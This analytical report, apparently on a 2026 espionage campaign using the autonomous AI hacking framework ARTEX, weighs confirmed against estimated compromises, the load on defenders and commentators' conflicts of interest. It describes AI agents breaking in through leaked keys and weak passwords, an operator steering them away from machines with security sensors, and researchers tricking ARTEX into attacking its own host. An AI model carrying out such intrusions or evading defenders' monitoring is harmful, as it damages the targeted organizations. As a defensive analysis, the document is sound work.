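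The chance of compromising a real organization is the product of three chances:

p = a × b × c

Here a is the chance that the organization has a weakness the agents could use, b is the chance that they find and exploit it if nobody interferes, and c is the chance that defenders don't stop them first. The Dutch test with the GitLab server measured something close to b alone. The researchers had made sure there was a weakness, so a was 1, and nobody was defending the server, so c was also 1.

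An agent that looks excellent in a test can have a low success rate in a real campaign. The values in this example are invented but not absurd. If b is 90 percent, but only one organization in ten has a usable weakness and defenders stop half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, p is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 4.5 percent. Raising b to 100 percent would increase p only to 5 percent.

But a better model can also raise a, because whether a weakness is usable depends on the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol found no usable weaknesses at Zero Energy, but the Astra models found some. As models improve, organizations that were safe from last year's agents can become possible targets without changing anything.

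Defenders have an advantage in c because agents tend to be noisy. The Dutch NCSC reports that the tools find creative ways around some defenses and then fall back on crude steps that leave obvious traces in the victim's logs. In a test without defenders, those traces don't hurt the agent. A real security team could block the agent's address, disable the account it was using or disconnect the server, and the agent would have to start again.

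Real organizations can also be easier to enter than a test network. They have former employees' accounts, forgotten servers and passwords that leaked years ago, and attackers can use what they already know about a target, as Vapor Panda's operator did in Greece. The lack of a security team in AISI's test is also sometimes realistic. At DIVD, nobody looked at the alert for more than seven hours.

For these reasons, we can't estimate Vapor Panda's compromises by multiplying a test result by 200. The 12 out of 12 from Zero Energy would give 200 compromises, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would give none. Tests are more useful for tracking change over time, because AISI can test a new model on the same range under the same conditions and see whether it gets further than the last one.

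### Which weaknesses the agents used

The known intrusions relied mostly on old, ordinary security mistakes. Meyers told Kapko that the attacks showed nothing new apart from their speed and scale, and Trent writes that the AI "simply found the old mistakes faster, in more places, in parallel". The cases with enough published detail mostly fit this account, with one important exception.

| Kind of weakness | Example | Would routine maintenance have fixed it? |
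|---|---|---|
| Keys still valid years after they leaked | Greek government body | Yes, by changing the keys |
| Management service without a login | A pharmaceutical company Vapor Panda attacked | Yes, by requiring a login |
| Known kinds of flaw, combined with overly broad permissions | Another pharmaceutical company Vapor Panda attacked | Probably, by correcting the settings and limiting the permissions |
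| Guessable password | Semiconductor company in the Cairn campaign | Yes, by requiring stronger passwords |
| Previously unknown software flaws | DIVD | No, because no fix existed yet |

The pattern extends beyond these cases. Lahousse, summarizing a week of warnings from several European agencies, writes that attackers have become faster and cheaper rather than smarter, and that they get in mainly through passwords, administration systems and known flaws. According to EconoTimes, Google's yearly report on its 2025 investigations also attributes most successful intrusions to human mistakes and weaknesses in organizations' systems. Those investigations predate ARTEX, so agents appear to be exploiting much the same problems that people did.

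The exception is DIVD, where the intruder, probably using ARTEX, broke in through two previously unknown flaws in the institute's helpdesk software. It isn't clear whether the agents discovered the flaws or the operator supplied them. Either way, an organization that had installed every available update could have been compromised in the same way.

The list may also be biased, because investigators can easily recognize a leaked key or an open management service, while an intrusion through an unknown flaw may remain unexplained or undetected. Old mistakes are probably still the main cause, but perhaps by a smaller margin than the published cases suggest.

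An organization's own risk has much the same form as E. It is the chance that somebody attacks it multiplied by the chance that the attack succeeds. If a group has time to attack 20 organizations picked at random from 2,000 of interest, each has a 1 percent chance of being chosen. If agents let the group attack 200, the chance is 10 percent. An organization with a forgotten key would then face ten times the risk from that group, even if the agents were no better at breaking in than the people they replaced.

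Making more attempts changes who is likely to become a victim. With only 20 attempts, the group would presumably concentrate on the most valuable organizations, but with 200 it can also try minor agencies. It still chooses its targets by value, but how well each one maintains its systems has more influence on which of them it compromises. The risk rises most for organizations that were safe mainly because attackers had no time for them.

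Large organizations aren't necessarily safer, even if they look after their systems well. Suppose a company has 500 systems reachable from the internet, and each has a 0.2 percent chance of a serious, unnoticed mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A person may never get to the one bad system, but an agent that works through all 500 probably will. This would fit the two pharmaceutical companies, which presumably had security staff and ample money.

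### What failed attempts cost defenders

A failed attack still takes up defenders' time, because someone has to investigate it to learn that it failed. As an invented example, if defenders notice every attempt, and investigating a compromise takes 300 hours while ruling one out takes four, then nine compromises would take 2,700 hours. The 191 failures would take 764 hours, more than a fifth of the total. With 2,000 attempts and the same nine compromises, failures would take up about three quarters of the total.

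The attacker's costs are much lower. At €2, the price in the Dutch test, an attack costs less than a few minutes of an analyst's pay. Real attacks probably cost more, judging by Vapor Panda's token use, but a failed one can still easily cost the defender more than the attacker.

In November 2026 several companies reported that incident responders, who investigate and stop break-ins, were running out of capacity. Executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll said that some organizations seeking emergency help had been turned away, according to a 9 November NBC News report relayed by EconoTimes. Google-owned Mandiant said that demand had accelerated over the previous two months. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that response firms worldwide were at capacity and that some were turning away cases.

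The insurance broker Marsh said that incidents were increasing faster than response firms could hire and train people. Clients who pay a retainer, an advance fee for help, may get priority, while other organizations may have to wait until a team is free. Smaller organizations are probably less likely to have a retainer, and while they wait, an intruder has more time to explore the network and install more backdoors. A large number of attempts could therefore make some successful attacks worse, even if it didn't make them more common.

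The reports are only indirect evidence about failed attempts. Organizations normally call in outside responders when they know of or suspect a break-in, so much of the extra demand could come from successful attacks. Some of it presumably comes from false alarms, but none of the firms gave a breakdown, and NBC didn't say how many organizations had been refused. The firms also sell the services they describe as scarce, which gives them some reason to emphasize the shortage.

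EconoTimes also points out that the reports don't establish that AI caused the shortage, and Mandiant's year had been busy even before demand accelerated. The timing fits, though. Google and Mandiant date their cases involving ARTEX and similar frameworks from late August, and Lahousse says Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Measuring how much of the load comes from attempts alone would require records of how many requests for help involved agents and how many of those turned out to be failed attacks.

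## Weigh how analysts and officials read the campaign

Nobody appears to have published an interpretation of the ratio of nine confirmed compromises to more than 200 targets. KIberblick considered scale the campaign's main novelty and reported the nine compromises without judging whether that was many or few. Trent gave the nine compromises and the 70 percent estimate in consecutive sentences but didn't try to reconcile them. Sabin mentioned only the number of targets.

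Kapko came closest to a verdict, calling the campaign "remarkably successful" in the line under his headline. That description relies on the estimate of 140 compromises, and it is fair if the estimate is roughly right. If the true number is much closer to nine, the campaign could still be remarkable, but only because of who the victims were.

Most other comments from experts and officials concern ARTEX in general, so they help explain the campaign only where they fit what Vapor Panda did.

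### More targets for the same mission

CrowdStrike sees the campaign as an escalation because earlier attackers used AI to help with individual break-ins, while Vapor Panda ran many at once. This let a small team pursue more targets than it could have by hand. Adam Meyers told Kapko that this was the first time CrowdStrike had seen a state group use agents on such a scale. Red Code describes the change as a move from isolated experiments to simultaneous intrusions.

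The claim about scale is well supported, since the campaign had far more targets than GTG-1002 or the Cairn attackers did. The move to simultaneous intrusions is less new than Red Code's description suggests, because both of those groups had already used agents against many organizations. Vapor Panda's campaign is better described as the largest known use of agents in this way.

It is harder to check whether the team was small and whether it could have done the same by hand, because CrowdStrike hasn't published how many people were involved or how many organizations the group previously attacked in a typical 11 days. Murky Panda may have reached more organizations without agents.

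CrowdStrike also thinks the group's mission hasn't changed, though KIberblick adds a "presumably" when reporting this. The group's continued interest in governments and think tanks and its use of a backdoor suited to lasting access support this view. But new orders would also produce a longer list of targets. Two of the best-documented intrusions were at pharmaceutical companies, a sector outside the group's earlier focus, so it may have received some new orders as well as new tools.

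Amazon reached a similar conclusion from other campaigns. Greig reports that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said frameworks like ARTEX had gone from experiments to sustained operations, and that smaller groups could now run several intrusion campaigns at once. This makes CrowdStrike's reading more plausible, but neither company's reading depends on how often the attacks succeed, because a small team would have gained reach whether it compromised nine organizations or 140.

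### How much skill does an attacker need?

The FBI put more emphasis on who can use the tool, warning in its November alert that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Meyers went further, telling ABC News that "now you only need the intent to be successful". In the same article, Guillaume Valadon of GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, said that even his grandmother could use the tool.

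Vapor Panda's campaign is good evidence that one group can attack many targets at once, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could do the same. The group has years of experience, and its operator supplied leaked keys and thought to look for computers without a particular sensor. A beginner could type the same target into ARTEX but would have had none of this to give the agents.

Meyers's remark is also hard to reconcile with nine confirmed compromises among more than 200 targets, unless most of the probable compromises are real. One could more easily defend the weaker claim that someone with little skill can now launch an attack that once required an expert, and that it will sometimes work against an organization that has neglected its systems.

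Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) has better evidence than most on this, because researchers at the Israeli security company looked inside consoles that attackers were using. They found that attackers could set an objective and leave the agents to pursue it, often with very little human involvement. Low involvement doesn't imply low skill, since an expert may also type only a single line. Vapor Panda's operator seems to have been more involved, at least in the intrusions CrowdStrike described.

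Justin Elze makes a related point in *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire*, written for TrustedSec, an American company that tests its clients' security. The model does the reasoning, the framework supplies the tools, and the installation determines what the agents can reach. Changing any of these can change the result, so analysts can tell very little about how capable an attack will be from the framework alone. Vapor Panda's results with ARTEX are therefore a poor guide to what a beginner could achieve with it, and vice versa.

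### Old techniques and conspicuous traffic

Microsoft judges that ARTEX adds speed but no new techniques, and the published intrusions mostly fit this view. Meyers told ABC News much the same and found it somewhat reassuring, because defenders already know how to stop these attacks.

Known defenses protect only the organizations that have put them in place. Elze argues that many companies have old or custom-built applications that nobody has tested for long, and that these have stayed safe because no attacker would take the time to break into them. "Limited attacker attention was never a control," he writes. The FBI lists several systems of this kind among those ARTEX is good at exploiting, such as supplier portals, legacy services and employee applications. Attacks that use old techniques could therefore have a high success rate or a low one.

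Attackers can change the source address of ARTEX's conspicuous traffic and how the software identifies itself, Greig reports. Microsoft therefore advises defenders to watch for the bursts of requests themselves.

A Tracebit experiment gives some idea of how conspicuous the agents are. Alessandro Brucato's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes running ARTEX 59 times in a test cloud that contained canaries, decoys such as fake passwords that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. Every run touched one, most within five minutes. If ARTEX had even a 5 percent chance of avoiding the decoys in each run, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of all 59 runs touching one.

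The result is strong evidence for that test cloud but weaker evidence for other networks. Tracebit sells canaries, so it presumably knows where to put them, and an operator who suspected decoys could tell the agents to be more careful. Most importantly, a decoy only raises an alarm, so somebody still has to respond.

Very few of the more than 200 targeted organizations have said publicly that they noticed Vapor Panda themselves, though we might expect many to have done so if ARTEX is so noisy. However, victims of espionage normally stay silent. In the one case with some public detail, Baros reported that a third party had to warn the Greek ministries. This is only one case, but it suggests that victims can miss even noisy attacks.

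### What speed costs the attacker

Joe Lin of Twenty thinks that attackers who use ARTEX gain speed but give up stealth and depth. Constantin quotes him as saying that "you're trading off on depth". Lin was speaking about such tools in general, but if the same is true of Vapor Panda, the group should have entered many organizations and gone far inside only a few.

The prediction holds if CrowdStrike's estimate of 140 probable compromises is right, because only nine of them led to confirmed post-exploitation. It fails if the group entered only about nine organizations, because the group then went further in most or all of them. The Greek and pharmaceutical intrusions also show that a fast campaign can include deep intrusions, since the operator could let the agents run quickly through most of the list and spend far longer on a few victims.

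John Hultquist of Google agrees that autonomous attacks may be easier to detect. But he told Sabin that this may not matter to criminals who only need to steal something valuable before defenders stop them. He also warned that state-backed hackers could use the speed of such attacks to disrupt critical systems. Nobody has reported sabotage in Vapor Panda's campaign.

The FBI similarly calls ARTEX intrusions "noisy", but TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) explains that the agents work faster than most people can investigate, so by the time someone reads the alert, the attacker may already be spreading through the network. Arve Kjoelen, Barracuda's security chief, also concluded from a break-in at his own company that defenders who wait to spot an attack will often be too late.

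Barracuda's case also shows that a noisy attack doesn't always leave a detailed record. Criminals using ARTEX got in with a credential that Barracuda had failed to cancel after it stopped working with a supplier. They reached stores of credentials that Barracuda used to collect data from its customers' systems. Its logs weren't detailed enough to rule out that the attackers had used those credentials, so the company replaced all its customer credentials.

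Amazon executives disagree slightly with Lin. In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports their view that attackers can move quickly and still blend in, even though the tools leave recognizable traces. Both views could be right, because an agent that guesses hundreds of passwords is conspicuous, while one that starts with a valid key, as in Greece, looks much like an employee until it begins to explore. Elze adds that "successful and noisy can describe the same intrusion", and that operators can choose to give up some speed to be less noticeable.

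### Can spies afford the noise?

Hultquist's argument holds for thieves because they can finish before anyone responds, but espionage usually takes longer. CrowdStrike (2025) wrote in its annual threat-hunting report that China-linked groups had become increasingly good at a "long game" of patient, hidden access. Its example was Glacial Panda, which explores telecommunications companies' networks and leaves so few traces that it blends into their normal traffic. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes another group that kept long-term access to its victims, including one it had entered in late 2023.

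Compared with these groups, Vapor Panda's campaign looks careless. CrowdStrike saw it from the first of its 11 days and published its findings about two days after it ended, along with traces that other defenders can search for. But the agents' conspicuous activity may have had little effect on how much CrowdStrike learned, because the controller exposed its own files. A slow and careful human team could also make that mistake.

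How much noise a spy can risk making depends on the goal. Copying a foreign ministry's mail may take hours, and the contents remain useful even if the ministry discovers the theft a week later, so Hultquist's point about thieves applies to that kind of spying too. Listening to a telecommunications network for years requires the intruder to stay hidden. Vapor Panda's mission of collecting access for later use seems closer to this long-term spying, so noise should do it real harm.

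A large number of footholds could make up for the noise. If defenders found and removed nine out of ten, a group that started with nine would probably have about one left. A group that started with 140 would have about 14, which many espionage groups would consider a good return on 11 days of work. Whether the noise was worth it therefore depends partly on the same disputed estimate as the success rate does.

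An intrusion that starts noisily can also go quiet once the agents have installed a backdoor, because the operator can then stop them and leave the backdoor unused for months. Vapor Panda evidently cared about hiding at this stage, because the operator told the agents to concentrate on machines without CrowdStrike's sensor.

China can lose more than one foothold when an intruder is caught, though. A ministry that finds a noisy intruder may replace its passwords, search the whole network, and discover a quieter Chinese group that had been there for years. Sending noisy agents into a target where China already has good access would not be worth the risk.

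State groups are nevertheless using ARTEX. Microsoft's list includes Salt Typhoon, which US agencies blame for breaching at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. This suggests that such groups consider the noise acceptable for at least some of their work. It could also mean that they haven't yet learned its drawbacks, which early adopters sometimes discover later. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers to deploy" a better tool.

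### Does a low confirmed share mean the agents are weak?

The best case for this view is that CrowdStrike confirmed only nine compromises among more than 200 targets, even though the agents had a human to steer them, leaked keys for at least one target and plenty of computing power. ARTEX is also easy to fool. Landymore (2026), in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That’s Terrorizing the World Right Now?*, describes how researchers at the Danish company Baldur tricked it into attacking the computer it was running on. The agent was suspicious of the trap they offered next but fell for a more elaborate version. A competent human intruder would probably have noticed something wrong sooner.

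The main problem with this argument is that it counts the attacks on about 180 organizations without a published outcome as failures. Agents that are easy to fool or detect can also still get in. Few organizations set traps like Baldur's, and agents that waste hours on one can still break into other organizations.

Tests also suggest that agents can be quite capable. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) covers an experiment in which researchers set 19 models against 300 servers without telling them anything specific about their targets. The best result was 69.3 percent, which makes it hard to argue that agents in general can't break into systems. The similarity to CrowdStrike's estimate of 70 percent is a coincidence and doesn't support that estimate. The servers were part of a controlled test, and Tech Times warns that the result isn't a real-world breach rate.

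Whether "weak" is a fair description also depends on the comparison. Nobelium's human operators, whom few people would call weak, compromised at most about 10 percent of the companies they targeted in one campaign.

### Do nine successes in 11 days mean they are strong?

There is also a good case for the opposite view. The nine confirmed compromises are a minimum, and none of the known victims, which include the three ministries that Bot Mutiny lists, was a small business with nobody in charge of security. A human team that got into them in 11 days would be considered dangerous.

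But anyone who makes 200 attempts can expect some successes. If the agents had only a 3 percent chance against each target, and the attacks were independent, they would still get into nine or more in about 15 percent of such campaigns. Foreign ministries also vary a great deal in how well they protect their networks, so the fact that a victim was a foreign ministry is not good evidence that its network was hard to enter.

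It's also unclear how much the agents contributed to the compromises. People supplied the keys in Greece, and Vapor Panda had been attacking governments for five years before it used AI. Material from earlier intrusions may have helped at other ministries too.

The nine confirmed compromises don't show which view is right, because the agents may have failed against almost all the other targets or CrowdStrike may have missed most of their successes. People will favor the first explanation if they already think agents are overrated and the second if they are worried about them.

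### What each speaker sells or answers for

Almost everyone who has commented on ARTEX based on direct evidence sells a defense against it, investigates attacks, or has some responsibility for the systems involved.

| Speaker | Subject of the comment | What the speaker sells or answers for |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | This campaign, and AI agents in general | Falcon, the sensor it recommends |
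| FBI | ARTEX in general | Investigating cyberattacks and warning the public |
| Microsoft | ARTEX in general | Security software, cloud services that attackers entered, and GitHub, where the developer published ARTEX |
| Amazon | ARTEX in general | Cloud services and their security |
| Joe Lin of Twenty | ARTEX and similar tools | Offensive hacking tools |
| John Hultquist of Google | Autonomous attacks in general | Mandiant's incident response and Google's security products |
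| Check Point | ARTEX in general | Firewalls and other security products |
| Tracebit | ARTEX in its own tests | Decoys |
| TrustedSec | ARTEX and similar tools | Security testing and advice |
| Barracuda | The break-in at its own company | Security products, and the credential it failed to cancel |

CrowdStrike's commercial interest matters most because nearly everything known about the campaign comes from the company. According to Trent, CrowdStrike's advice includes putting real-time endpoint sensors on every machine, including internal servers. The day after it published the report, the company announced that OverWatch, the team that had spotted the campaign, would also cover AI and Google's cloud. The operator's instruction to avoid machines with Falcon is also good publicity for CrowdStrike, since it implies that the attackers feared the product.

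CrowdStrike's advice to install more sensors is still sensible if attackers look for machines without them, although a competitor's product might work as well. CrowdStrike also recommended changing old keys and limiting the permissions of cloud accounts, which customers can do without buying anything from the company.

CrowdStrike's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the figure of 140 than the nine confirmed compromises, which are probably the figure it affects least. A company that wanted to frighten customers would have put 140 in the headline of its own report.

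Google has a similar conflict of interest. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns about autonomous attacks and promotes its AI Threat Defense product. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to dealing with these frameworks, appears beside an invitation to contact Mandiant. Hultquist's remark that autonomous attacks are easier to detect doesn't obviously help sell AI Threat Defense or Mandiant's services, so it is somewhat more credible.

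Lin's company could benefit if customers believe a free Chinese tool is loud and shallow, because they would then have a reason to pay for something better. He also probably knows more than most commentators about what attackers give up when they hurry. Microsoft, the FBI and Tracebit support his point about stealth. His point about depth has less support, so his commercial interest should weigh more heavily against it.

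Microsoft's finding that ARTEX uses only old techniques is well supported, but it is also convenient for a company whose customers were among the victims, because it puts much of the blame on whoever left the weakness open. Barracuda has a different reason to emphasize speed, since an attack at machine speed is a more flattering explanation for a breach than a forgotten credential, though both explanations seem to be true.

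The FBI doesn't sell anything, but officials are more likely to be criticized for failing to warn than for warning too strongly. The FBI's claim about people with minimal expertise could reflect that pressure, because the alert's notable cases include attackers whom Microsoft links to China's government.

Agreement among security companies is weaker evidence than it looks because, although they compete, they all benefit if customers believe that the threat is serious and that the right purchases can contain it. Almost any of them could have offered Meyers's conclusion, "It's not hopeless, but you've got to take action." It may well be correct, but it adds little evidence compared with a transcript, a log or a count that another investigator can check.
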